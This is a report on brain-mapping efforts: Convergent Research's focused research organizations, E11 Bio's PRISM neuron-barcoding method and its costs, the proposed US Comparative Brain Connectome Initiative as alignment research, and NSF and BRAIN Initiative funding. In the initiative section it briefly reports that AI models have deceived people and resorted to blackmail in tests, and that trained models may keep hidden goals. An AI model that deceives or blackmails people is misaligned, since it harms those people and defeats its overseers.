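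Marblestone thinks a comprehensive effort would cost "low billions" of dollars. Even $1 billion would be nearly seven times the high estimate for Convergent's three American brain FROs. He considers the effort cheap compared with the trillions of dollars going into AI processors, and for the AI industry it would be. But the industry isn't offering to pay, and AI laboratories showed little interest when he approached them several years ago. Philanthropists have far less money and must weigh a connectome against everything else they could fund, including safety research on existing AI systems.

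### The record so far

Convergent's FROs have produced useful tools and data. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone lists several, including the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets, a global atlas for one method of removing carbon dioxide with the ocean, and a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins. The protein measurement improvement is a big advance, although Rodriques gives a hundredfold cost reduction as an example of a suitable FRO goal. Forest tested its brain implant in people less than three years after Forest started, which is very fast for such a device.

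The most influential product is probably Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind used it to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People at Microsoft and elsewhere had worked on Lean for years before it became an FRO, so it is a poor example of Marblestone's claim to MIT that "no other entity could have released these tools". Convergent contributed more engineers and a dedicated organization.

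Lean can automatically check whether an AI system's proof is correct, so AI companies can use it to train models to reason. Programmers could use the same method to prove that software is secure. Lean has therefore helped AI capabilities and may also help safety, but because anyone can use it, its developers can't ensure that the benefits arrive together. A public connectome would raise the same issue, because a company could use it only to study how the brain learns. Convergent could in principle consider this when it screens for dangerous projects, but it hasn't said how it weighs AI capabilities.

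There is less evidence about what happens to an FRO when its term ends. Marblestone says a small number have become new nonprofits. CHI-FRO has moved from Convergent to the Probabilistic Computing Foundation, according to Convergent Research's *CHI-FRO*. The move may give CHI-FRO a longer-term home, but it also means Convergent's portfolio includes an organization it no longer runs.

Forest is the most prominent case. Merge Labs, the company that grew out of it, raised $252 million, 18 times Schmidt's gift to Forest. Sumner Norman, a founder of both, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that he had begun to think about a startup that could bring ultrasound to more people. Convergent welcomed the investment as proof that the FRO model works and said that Forest and Merge would remain partners.

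The case of Forest and Merge shows that donors can fund the risky early stage of a technology and investors will then fund the rest. It doesn't show that the public will get the resulting tool, because Convergent has promised free research use of what Forest invented but not of what Merge adds.

Failures are harder to find. Marblestone and Gamick describe problems with management, milestones and fundraising, but they name no FRO that closed early or missed its main goal. FROs are supposed to take large risks, so some ought to fail. If none does, either the projects were safer than Convergent believed or the teams changed their goals as they went. A list comparing each FRO's original targets with its results would help donors tell which had happened.

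Defenders of FROs can reasonably say it is too early to judge them. Marblestone thinks ten years is a fair period, which for the first FROs ends in 2031. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments". Governments are backing the model before the results are known. In late 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a pilot programme of up to $1 billion for independent research organizations. That could pay for 20 to 50 organizations of an FRO's size, at $20–50 million each.

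A government competition could also provide a comparison group, which private matchmaking can't. The foundation could check whether a university, a company or another donor later built or funded the tools proposed by teams that narrowly missed selection. If most of those tools appeared within a few years, the gap that Convergent exists to fill would be smaller than its founders think.

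## E11 Bio

E11 Bio, a focused research organization (FRO) in Alameda, California, is trying to make connectomes of mammals about 100 times cheaper. Andrew Payne leads it, with Jun Axup as chief operating officer. Convergent Research gives 2021 as the founding year, while Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains* (2025), says Payne launched it in 2022. Convergent paid for the reporting behind Balwit's article.

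Convergent names Eric and Wendy Schmidt, James Fickel, the Hearst Foundations, and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation as E11's backers. It doesn't publish how much each gave, but its FROs usually start with $20–50 million, which is the best guide to E11's budget. Fickel supports brain mapping partly because he wants AI to have human values. The others may have given to support medicine or basic science.

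### Why connectomes are expensive

Neurons are hard to trace because they have branches far thinner than a hair that can run for millimetres. In the standard method, technicians cut the brain into extremely thin sections, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and line up the images. AI software then follows each neuron from section to section.

The software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges several neurons into one. People have to find and fix these errors by hand, which is called proofreading. In a recent study of mouse visual cortex, proofreaders made more than a million corrections to trace about 1,500 neurons, or roughly 670 per neuron. At that rate, a whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would need about 47 billion corrections.

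*Scaling up connectomics* (2023), a report from the British health research charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading a mouse brain with current technology might take 100,000 person-years. Proofreading the fruit fly brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The fly brain has about 140,000 neurons, so the rate was about 4,200 neurons per person-year. Wellcome's estimate implies a rate of only 700 for the mouse, which is plausible because mouse neurons are much bigger.

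Damaged tissue is another problem, because if a few sections tear or go missing, the software loses every neuron that passes through them and the map breaks into separate blocks. When E11 described its method in October 2025, nobody had traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in all three dimensions. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

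### How PRISM works

E11's method, PRISM, gives neurons molecular labels so that software can tell them apart. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary brain images to a black-and-white subway map. Where two lines cross, it is hard to tell which is which, but colour makes it easy.

1. **Label the neurons.** Researchers make 18 versions of a protein that spreads throughout a cell, each with a different short tag. They put the gene for each version into a harmless virus and inject a mixture of the viruses into a mouse's brain. Each neuron picks up a random selection, and the resulting combination of tags is its barcode.
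2. **Expand the tissue.** They later remove the brain, slice it, and soak a slice in a gel similar to the one in babies' nappies. The gel absorbs water and stretches the tissue to five times its original size in every direction. An ordinary light microscope can then show synapses, the contacts between neurons.
3. **Read the tags.** Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes attach to a few of the tags, and the researchers photograph the slice. They strip the antibodies off with heat and repeat the process with others.
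4. **Trace the neurons.** An AI model estimates whether neighbouring points in the image belong to the same cell. It uses both the cell's shape and its barcode, so it is less likely to merge two neurons that touch.
5. **Join the broken pieces.** Another program averages the barcode along each traced piece and compares it with those of nearby pieces. If two barcodes match closely, it joins the pieces.

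Eighteen tags allow 2<sup>18</sup> − 1, or 262,143, barcodes, not counting a cell with no tags. Earlier methods used about seven fluorescent colours, which give at most 128 combinations. Other researchers label cells with RNA, which allows far more combinations, but RNA doesn't fill the cell, so it can't show the cell's shape.

The final step depends on a barcode looking the same along a neuron's whole length. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan et al., 2025) checked this by comparing each tag's brightness in the cell body with its brightness at the far end of the longest branch. The two were closely related, with an R² of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

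### What the pilot found

Park and colleagues tested PRISM on a piece of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They imaged it 12 times to detect the 18 tags and five synaptic proteins. Of the 298 cell bodies in the piece, 146 (49%) had at least one tag. Among the tagged cells, 80% had a barcode that no other cell in the piece shared.

To measure the benefit of barcodes, the researchers traced the labelled neurons twice, once from a single-colour image and once with the barcodes.

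| Measure | Single colour | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance traced before an error, as a share of the maximum | 0.046 | 0.18 |
| Overall error score (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.163 |
| Corrections still needed | 1,466 | 690 |

These figures don't include the joining of broken pieces. On a smaller test area, joining raised the distance score from 0.446 to 0.610 and cut the overall error score from 0.154 to 0.086. It also joined some pieces from different neurons, and the false-merge score rose from 0.010 to 0.029. Park and colleagues report a combined improvement of about eightfold in error-free tracing distance.

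The eightfold improvement is impressive for a pilot, but it was measured against a single-colour light image of the same neurons, so it doesn't show that PRISM is eight times better or cheaper than electron microscopy. About half the cells had no tags, and the researchers traced only the labelled ones, whereas a connectome has to include them all. Park and colleagues list complete mapping as future work, which would combine PRISM with greater expansion and a stain that shows every cell.

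The preprint's abstract also claims that PRISM reconnects neurons across gaps of hundreds of microns (thousandths of a millimetre), but the evidence for this comes from a simulation. Reconnecting neurons across such gaps would solve much of the problem of lost sections. In the real data, the program joined pieces only about 10 microns apart, and a reader on Sciety, a site for discussing preprints, looked for a real example of a long reconnection and found none. The reader also noticed that accuracy improved quickly from three tags to six but had nearly levelled off by 12 to 18, which suggests that something other than the number of tags now limits short-range joining. More tags should still help with longer gaps, where the program has more candidates to choose from.

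PRISM can also record things an electron microscope can't. By staining proteins on both sides of a synapse, the team found about 9 million synapses in the piece and could usually tell which neuron each belonged to. They also found that the large, thorn-shaped structures where some hippocampal neurons receive signals tend to be similar in size to their neighbours on the same branch. Their detailed analysis of synapses on whole neurons, however, used only six proofread cells.

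E11 has released much of this work. According to E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology*, anyone, including companies, can use the images and E11's main image-processing software if they share adaptations on the same terms, but the DNA for making barcodes is only for non-commercial use. A laboratory with a fluorescence microscope can therefore try the method without waiting for E11 to map a whole brain.

### From a crumb to a whole brain

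The pilot covered about 10 million cubic microns, or 0.01 cubic millimetres. That is one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain and a little over half the volume of a fruit fly's brain, which Collins and colleagues put at 0.0175 cubic millimetres.

In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) planned to increase the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year, and predicted a complete mouse connectome within five years. Five tenfold increases would give a factor of 100,000, more than the 50,000 needed. Starting from the pilot, the plan would have required about 0.1 cubic millimetres by the end of 2025 and 1 cubic millimetre by the end of 2026.

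E11 doesn't appear to have published a map of either size. As of May 2026, the newest entries on E11 Bio's *Latest Blog* were from October 2025 and were about the pilot. The largest complete brain map is still a fruit fly's, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *A connectomics milestone*.

E11 may be further along than its publications suggest. In November 2026, E11 Bio's *Careers* advertised a job keeping "petabytes of imaging data" moving from the microscopes to finished volumes. A petabyte is hundreds of times larger than the pilot's final images, which contain about 100 billion points in each of 23 channels, or a few terabytes in total. Some of the increase could come from finer images rather than more tissue, so the job ad doesn't show how much of a brain E11 has imaged.

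Labelling more cells also requires more distinct barcodes. In simulations based on the pilot, Park and colleagues found that 18 tags could label about a million cells with 100,000 different barcodes. But some barcodes are much more common than others, so even with only 5,000 labelled cells, about half would share a barcode with another cell. They suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. Thirty tags allow about 1.07 billion combinations, or 15 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons.

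That would be enough only if the viruses spread the tags much more evenly than in the pilot, where each tag reached an average of 22% of labelled cells. If 30 tags each reached 22% of cells independently, there would effectively be about 7 million combinations, and a typical neuron would share its barcode with around ten others. This wouldn't be a serious problem, because the program compares only nearby pieces and the other ten would probably be far away. It would matter more if E11 wanted to follow a neuron across a large missing block of tissue.

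### Can E11 do it for $100 million?

The cost of a mouse connectome is usually given as $10 billion by older methods and $100 million with PRISM. Balwit takes the larger figure from Wellcome and the smaller one from E11, which expects to deliver a mouse connectome with collaborators in five years. By October 2025, Payne and colleagues were describing "a clear path" to a hundredfold cost reduction, but they gave no date.

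The $10 billion figure is reasonable. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Wellcome's report put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion, with the work taking up to 17 years. Costs for smaller brains imply similar totals. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which introduces the survey that the Foresight Institute helped to fund, puts recent work on larval zebrafish at about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. The fruit fly connectome cost more than $40 million, or about $290 per neuron, and at that price a mouse brain would cost about $20 billion. At $100 million, E11 would be spending $1.43 per neuron.

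Payne's own cost breakdown, which he adapted from Wellcome's report, shows what would have to change.

| Step | Cost with electron microscopy | Saving Payne expects | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times | $30 million |
| Aligning images and tracing by computer | $800 million | 10–100 times | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Nearly all | Not stated |

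Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but the figures in his breakdown give 86% to 95%. Even if proofreading cost nothing, the other steps would still cost $1.1 billion. E11 needs all three savings to reach its target.

If imaging and computing cost as little as Payne hopes, $62 million of the $100 million would be left for proofreading. Wellcome's estimates imply that a person-year costs $70,000 to $210,000, so $62 million would pay for at most about 900 person-years instead of 100,000. Proofreading would have to become more than 100 times faster. In the pilot, before the joining step, barcodes roughly halved the number of corrections compared with a single-colour image. Joining reduced errors further, but the published results are still far from a hundredfold reduction in human work.

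The cost of imaging may be harder to reduce than the table suggests. PRISM photographs the same tissue repeatedly, and complete mapping will probably require greater expansion. Schons mentions a method that enlarges tissue 20 times in each direction. This would turn half a cubic centimetre of mouse brain into four litres of gel, and the microscope would have to scan 64 times as much material as with fivefold expansion.

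Storage is another problem. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times the target for the whole project. He proposes compressing the images as they arrive. This is probably unavoidable, but if the software turns out to have discarded detail by mistake, nobody will be able to check the original images.

Better software might solve the proofreading problem without barcodes. Google's PATHFINDER, which works from the shapes of neurons, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, according to Schons. A mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours at that rate. If those are hours of human work with the software's help, they come to roughly 3,700 person-years, or about a twenty-seventh of Wellcome's estimate. That is still too much work for a $100 million project, but it is a large improvement, and the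 software could also benefit the electron-microscope projects that the NIH funds. PRISM could use the same kind of software, so barcodes and software may work best together. But if software alone becomes good enough, E11's barcodes will be less valuable than its cheaper microscopes and its ability to label molecules.

Schons once found the idea of emulating a brain absurd, partly because of Wellcome's figures. He now thinks a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million is plausible because of greater expansion, E11's barcodes and PATHFINDER. His view gives E11's target some support, but it depends on combining all three, which no one has yet done on a large piece of brain.

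Payne suggests that once someone has paid to develop the method and buy the microscopes, each additional mouse connectome might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million. These estimates exclude the initial costs, so they shouldn't be compared with the $10 billion for the first connectome. Marblestone and Payne assume a similar price in their proposal to map five small mammals for $150 million.

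Even $100 million is two to five times the usual starting budget of an FRO, so E11's present funding is better seen as paying for a method than for a mouse connectome. Convergent's FROs also last only three to seven years. One that began in 2021 would normally end by 2028, before Payne's five-year prediction runs out in December 2029. E11 will probably need a second round of funding or a larger organization to take over the mapping.

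### Payne's case for AI safety

Payne set out his safety argument in a talk at the Foresight Institute's workshop in May 2024, which Rao summarizes. He thinks that connectomics could speed up work on AI alignment in three ways:

- Researchers could find the circuits that encode social instincts and control learning, then use them in the design of brain-inspired AI.
- A connectome could make whole brain emulation easier by reducing the number of things a modeller has to guess.
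- Better brain-computer interfaces could keep people involved as they explore ways to align AI.

The argument about social instincts is the most relevant to E11's work, since it is hard to understand a circuit without knowing what connects to what. Steven Byrnes and Adam Marblestone support connectomics for the same reason. PRISM might be particularly useful here because reward circuits depend heavily on chemical signals. If researchers can stain for the molecules that receive those signals, a PRISM map could show details that an ordinary wiring diagram leaves out. So far, E11 has demonstrated this staining for a few synapse proteins in the hippocampus, but not in the deeper regions where most of the relevant circuits lie.

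There is already some evidence for the emulation argument. Balwit describes a model of the fruit fly's visual system in which researchers fixed the connections among about 45,000 neurons to match a connectome and let training adjust other properties, such as how strongly the neurons affect each other. After the model was trained to detect motion, its simulated neurons behaved much like real ones. The fixed wiring had ruled out so many possibilities that training could find a realistic answer. But motion detection is a well-defined training task, and nobody knows how to write a similar one for kindness.

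Payne says less about how interfaces would help, and a mouse connectome seems least necessary for them, since companies are already building interfaces without one.

Mice have social instincts, and the older parts of their brains resemble ours, but people who want AI to keep promises or respect strangers would eventually want to check their findings in humans. Collins and colleagues put the human brain at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. At $100 million per mouse-sized volume, mapping all of it would cost $240 billion. Mapping only the human hypothalamus and brainstem would be far cheaper and would cover many of the circuits that matter most for Payne's argument.

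The choice of which brain region to map affects risk as well as cost. Payne's 2024 plan for PRISM lists continual learning and energy efficiency among the human-like abilities that a mouse connectome might give AI, with "enhanced AI safety" as an additional benefit. A whole-brain map would include the cortex as well as the circuits for social instincts, so an open map could help companies build more capable AI. Safety researchers may still gain more from it than AI developers, because innate circuits have specific wiring, whereas learning in the cortex depends on how connections change over time.

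Payne told the workshop that these applications could produce results within a decade, by 2034. That may be too late. Schons began studying brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but he has become less certain that it will help, because AI is developing so quickly. He now puts more weight on brain emulation's value for science and medicine.

The mission statement on E11 Bio's home page is to make whole-brain connectomics cheap and accessible for "transformative neuroscience", and it doesn't mention AI safety. Payne and colleagues do mention "safer and human-like AI" in their announcement of PRISM, alongside curing brain disorders and simulating the brain. Payne described his motives to Balwit in terms of finding treatments. Two of his grandparents died of neurodegenerative diseases during his doctorate.

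One good map could serve all of these aims, but they lead to different choices about what to map first. For Alzheimer's disease, the hippocampus is a sensible place to start, and a researcher comparing healthy and diseased brains would want many small samples. Someone working on AI safety would rather have one complete map of the circuits that make a mouse care for its young. A donor who gives to E11 for AI safety could ask it to map those circuits first.

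## The proposal for a US comparative brain connectome programme

Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne want the US government to map five mammal brains, partly to help AI developers give their systems better goals. Their proposed Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative (CBCI) would cost $150 million. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published the plan, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, in a collection of projects meant to prepare the world for advanced AI.

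Both authors could benefit from the project. Marblestone runs Convergent Research, and Payne runs E11 Bio, whose neuron-labelling method the project would build on. They disclose these roles and describe the new organization as a "sibling" of E11, but they don't say who would run it. NSF could reduce the conflict of interest by holding an open competition and asking specialists in electron microscopy, the main rival method, to help judge it.

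### Five brains for $150 million

Congress would add $30 million a year for five years to the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of basic research outside medicine. NSF would pay a new focused research organization (FRO) through its "other transaction" authority, which allows more flexible terms than an ordinary grant. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage. The other $100 million would cover staff, materials, cloud computing and data maintenance.

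NSF joined the BRAIN Initiative in 2013, but Marblestone and Payne point out that Congress later provided multi-year funding only for the NIH's part. They chose a focused research organization (FRO) because neither companies nor universities are set up to make free brain maps on this scale.

The proposal promises five species but lists five brains from four:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse;
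- a prairie vole, which forms lasting bonds with one mate;
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and more closely related to primates;
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in a colony where most animals help to raise a queen's young instead of breeding.

By comparing them, the authors hope to learn which reward circuits mammals share and which vary with their social lives.

| Year | What the FRO would deliver |
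|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a public set of images covering 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | A complete connectome of the male mouse, with labels for cell types and the main chemicals neurons use to signal |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer that any AI laboratory can search |
| 4 | Connectomes of the three other species, and a public hackathon where alignment researchers look for circuits that steer behaviour |
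| 5 | Finished datasets, access for outside users who cover their costs, and a workshop with other agencies on treatments and brain-inspired chips |

The female mouse has no date.

This schedule is very fast. CBCI's first-year target is 1,000 times the volume of E11's published pilot. One team in NIH's connectomics programme, *BRAIN CONNECTS*, plans to image as much as that first-year target over its whole project, and calls the result "unprecedentedly large". In its second year, CBCI would have to image 50 times its first-year target and trace every neuron in that volume.

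The budget is tight too, with almost no room for a method that works less well than its developers hope. It averages $30 million per brain, while E11's target for a first mouse connectome is $100 million. If CBCI spent that much on its first brain, it would have $50 million left for the other four, or $12.5 million each. Payne thinks extra mouse brains might eventually cost as little as $10 million, so this isn't impossible, but a tree shrew's brain is several times larger than a mouse's.

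Besides alignment, the proposal cites expected benefits of the maps for research on autism, schizophrenia and depression, and for the design of chips that use less energy. But the choice of animals best fits the interest in social behaviour. A purely medical project would probably map more mice, including some with versions of human diseases, before it mapped a naked mole-rat.

### The argument for alignment

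The case for CBCI as AI safety spending has six steps:

1. Mammals mostly get along partly because circuits deep in the brain produce several reward signals, which sometimes compete. These signals lead animals to bond, care for their young and play.
2. AI systems also learn from rewards, but they have no similar set of circuits to keep their drives in check.
3. Whole-brain connectomes of several species would show the wiring of the reward circuits.
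4. Scientists could use the wiring to work out how the circuits decide what to reward.
5. AI developers could use the same principles to write better reward functions.
6. The results would arrive in time to influence the AI systems that matter most.

Marblestone and Payne worry that current training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly, change its behaviour but not its hidden goals. They compare such a model to a sociopath who cooperates without caring about anyone, and note that AI models have deceived people and resorted to blackmail in tests.

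One weakness in the proposal's argument is that sociopaths have the same basic mammalian reward circuits as everyone else, so having these circuits doesn't guarantee concern for others. To learn what makes the difference, scientists would need to compare caring and uncaring members of the same species, but CBCI would map only one animal per species.

Evolution also shaped these rewards to spread an animal's genes, often by making it kind to some animals and hostile to others. Naked mole-rats work hard for their own colony and attack those from other colonies. An AI with similar instincts might be loyal to its developer, or to copies of itself, and dangerous to everyone else.

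### Does wiring show what a circuit does?

Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the fruit fly connectome, considers a wiring diagram "necessary (but not sufficient!)" for understanding how circuits process information, according to his profile at the Larner College of Medicine. For example, scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986 but still can't fully predict how the worm behaves.

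CBCI would map wiring and label cell types and the main signalling chemicals. The labels would help, but reward circuits also depend on each neuron's receptors, which determine how it responds to a chemical. Earlier research has linked pair bonding in prairie voles partly to where their brains have receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, so a map without receptors might miss part of the reason for including the vole. The plan contains no commitment to map receptors, although E11's staining method might be able to do so.

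Comparing one mouse brain with one prairie vole brain has a separate problem. The two species differ in diet, senses and much else besides mating habits, and individuals within each species also differ. Scientists therefore couldn't tell which of the thousands of differences in wiring were related to bonding. Comparing several prairie voles with several voles of a related species that doesn't form pairs would be more informative.

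CBCI could map more animals if it mapped only the regions that contain the reward circuits. But a partial map would show fibres arriving from the cortex without showing where they started, which matters because, in Steven Byrnes's theory, learned ideas in the cortex trigger innate reactions deeper in the brain. A reasonable compromise would be to map one whole brain and many smaller samples.

Jain and Lichtman (2026) suggest in an essay on AI and connectomics that AI could turn wiring maps into detailed simulations that predict what a circuit will do. If they are right, scientists could test a simulated reward circuit thousands of times, much as they now test digital twins of the visual cortex. But they would still need recordings from living animals to check the simulation, whereas CBCI plans to make maps.

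### Would it work in a language model?

A vole's reward circuits respond to smells, touch and the behaviour of other voles, none of which a language model receives. A language model also does most of its learning by predicting text, before anyone gives it rewards. Copying the circuits directly would therefore achieve nothing, and developers could borrow only general principles, such as giving an AI several rewards that limit each other, or linking a simple innate signal to a complicated learned idea.

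Such principles might be valuable, but researchers could start testing them without a connectome. They could train one model on a single reward and another on several competing rewards, then measure how often each cheats. If competing rewards made no difference, the details of a mouse's wiring would seem less likely to help. If competing rewards reduced cheating, neuroscientists would know what to look for in the maps.

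CBCI's budget doesn't mention any experiments of this kind, and the first event it plans for alignment researchers is the hackathon in year four. Five percent of the money, or $7.5 million, would pay for a small team to run such experiments from the first year. This would also let the project find out early if its maps were unlikely to help.

Marblestone has acknowledged elsewhere that the circuits would be more useful to someone building a brain-like AI. The proposal describes the maps less cautiously, as a possible "reference design" for AI laboratories.

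### Byrnes's case for connectomics

Even if AI developers learned something from the maps, it might help them make AI more capable but not kinder. Byrnes considered this problem in 2023 and concluded that better connectomics would, on balance, reduce the risk from AI.

He thinks a connectome of the cortex mostly records what an animal has already learned, much like the numbers inside a trained AI model, and gives only indirect evidence about how the animal learned it. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of specialized circuits, each with wiring suited to its own job. Scientists rarely study these circuits unless they are important in a disease, as hunger circuits are in obesity. Cheap maps would therefore, he argues, add more to our knowledge of motivation than of learning.

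Byrnes wants scientists to understand social instincts long before they understand the cortex. He thinks the field is doing the opposite, because most neuroscientists who are good at AI study the parts of the brain that learn.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts part of this, allowing that connectomics could be an exception, especially if researchers don't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. CBCI couldn't enforce that condition, since it would publish whole-brain maps for anyone to use. If the maps rule out some theories of how the brain learns, as Marblestone hopes, AI companies will get more information about learning from them than Byrnes expects.

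Byrnes is probably right that the maps would help safety more than capabilities, at least for projects that focus on the deeper regions. But his argument supports connectomics in general better than it supports mapping these five brains. He suspects that human social instincts differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so he would prefer human data. He also expects that making sense of any map will take a lot of analysis and further experiments.

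### Would it arrive in time?

Marblestone and Payne think new technology could cut the time to map one brain to two years, the length of a congressional term. The fruit fly connectome took more than a decade, according to Balwit, and a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons.

If CBCI received its first funding in October 2027 and met every deadline, the male mouse connectome would be ready in autumn 2029, those of the other species in autumn 2031 and the final datasets in autumn 2032. Scientists would then have to interpret the circuits, and AI developers would have to test reward functions based on them. The results would be unlikely to influence how companies train AI before the mid-2030s.

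Marblestone says that would be too late if transformative AI came by around 2027, and the AI systems of late 2026 are already very capable. CBCI could still help if companies later switched to brain-like designs, or if AI made the analysis much faster. These are reasonable hopes, but they justify spending $150 million on AI safety less strongly than the proposal's statement that there is still a "critical window" for new approaches.

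### Could X-Labs pay for it?

NSF now has a programme that could fund an organization like CBCI without a special appropriation. In May 2026, NSF renamed its planned Tech Labs programme X-Labs and announced $1.5 billion for it over the next decade, ten times the $150 million proposed for CBCI.

In August 2025, Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, proposed 25 independent "X-Labs" that would each receive $10–50 million a year for seven years, the American Institute of Physics reported. Marblestone and Payne designed CBCI to fit one of the types of award Watney proposed.

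The size of NSF's awards would suit CBCI. Stony Brook University's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* puts them at up to $1.5 million for a nine-month planning phase, then up to $50 million a year for two to three years, which may be renewed. NSF also wants full-time teams, pays them as they reach milestones, and uses the same kind of flexible contract proposed for CBCI.

CBCI fits the purpose of X-Labs less well. NSF wants teams to go beyond "publications and datasets" and develop technology that private investors will support, whereas CBCI would mainly produce free datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes X-Labs as a way to expand on what FROs have shown is possible, but FROs exist largely to build things that investors won't pay for.

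A connectomics team could still apply by presenting its microscopes as the main product. NSF's call for instrument proposals, *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging*, includes among its examples of suitable work sensors that follow the activity of a whole brain cell by cell and instruments designed to supply data for training AI. NSF excludes software that isn't part of an instrument, and basic research that couldn't lead to a widely useful technology. An application written to meet these rules would have little reason to mention AI alignment.

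The five topics that NSF announced for X-Labs in 2026 cover instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computing. None is specifically about connectomics. In September 2026, NSF asked the public to suggest further topics, which gave supporters of brain mapping a chance to propose it.

On 7 December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to select seven teams for planning awards under the instruments topic, in fields including microscopy and neuroscience. One of them, Theia Labs from Convergent Research, aims to map proteins and sugars inside tissue, one molecule at a time. If the method works in the brain, it might eventually show the receptors that a wiring diagram leaves out. NSF plans to start choosing teams for larger awards in June 2027.

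### The $19 million observatory

NSF funded connectomics before X-Labs. UT Austin's *Neuroscientist Receives Grant to Advance Understanding of Brain Structure* (2017) reports a $9 million award to Kristen Harris to study the brain in microscopic detail. In 2020, NSF gave more than $50 million over five years to four neuroscience teams. The US part of Harris's team, which included Bock, received $17.5 million of that, according to UT Austin's *International Project to Delve Into the Mysteries of Brain Connections* (2020).

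NSF's newest large award in the field went to Bock's own project, the National Connectomics and Ultrastructure Volume Observatory. The University of Vermont announced the five-year, $19 million grant in September 2026. *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory* (Flavin, 2026) reports that about $16 million will go to Bock and $3 million to the University of California San Diego. The observatory will receive an average of $3.8 million a year, about an eighth of what CBCI would receive.

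The observatory also has a different purpose. According to the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology*, it aims to give scientists across the country access to electron microscopy, which a handful of specialized laboratories now control. They might use it to study how learning changes the brain, how a shark's eye works, or how a parasite gets past the barrier that protects the brain. Senator Peter Welch, who helped secure the money, mentioned "safe and responsible AI-use" among the challenges the research could help meet. But the university treats AI as a tool for processing images, and any benefit to AI safety would be a by-product.

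Bock would rather do smaller projects that compare samples, at the request of researchers who lack the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). He doesn't want to spend the next part of his career on another "Mount Everest" of a connectome. CBCI, by contrast, would attempt five connectomes, each far larger than the fruit fly's.

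His approach could still help test the idea behind CBCI. A group interested in AI safety could ask the observatory to image the same small part of the hypothalamus in several prairie voles and several voles of a species that doesn't form pairs. If the wiring differed consistently between the two species, the case for mapping whole brains would be stronger. If it didn't, the important differences might lie in receptors or other chemistry, and Congress would have good reason to ask for a different plan before spending $150 million.

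## The US BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) is a US government programme that develops tools for studying the brain and pays scientists to use them. President Barack Obama announced it in 2013, and the first grants followed in 2014. Several agencies joined, including NSF, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the best-funded part. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025), that part has invested more than $3.5 billion since 2014. This is over twice what Astera has promised for the next decade.

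The NIH BRAIN Initiative funds neuroscience to improve health. Its *Inventing the Future* (2025), a summary of plans for the next ten years, justifies the work by estimating that a third of Americans live with a chronic brain disorder. The initiative pays for tools, such as better electrodes and maps of brain cells, that can help with many disorders rather than just one. It expects other parts of the NIH and private companies to turn these tools into treatments. People interested in AI safety can use the same tools.

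### Two sources of money

Congress funds the NIH's part in two ways. It sets the *base funding* each year through the ordinary budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The rest comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set aside extra money for a few research programmes. The law fixed the amount for each year from 2017 to 2026, and the amounts varied a lot.

The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*. The US government's fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

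| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if base funding stays the same | $234 million | None | $234 million |

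The initiative's funding problems began in 2023, even though its total budget reached a record that year. Cures Act money rose by $298 million, but Congress cut base funding by $238 million, replacing about half of the permanent funding with money that was due to run out. Congress didn't restore the base when the Cures Act payments fell. If base funding had stayed at $468 million, the initiative would have more money in 2027 than it had in 2026, even without the Cures Act.

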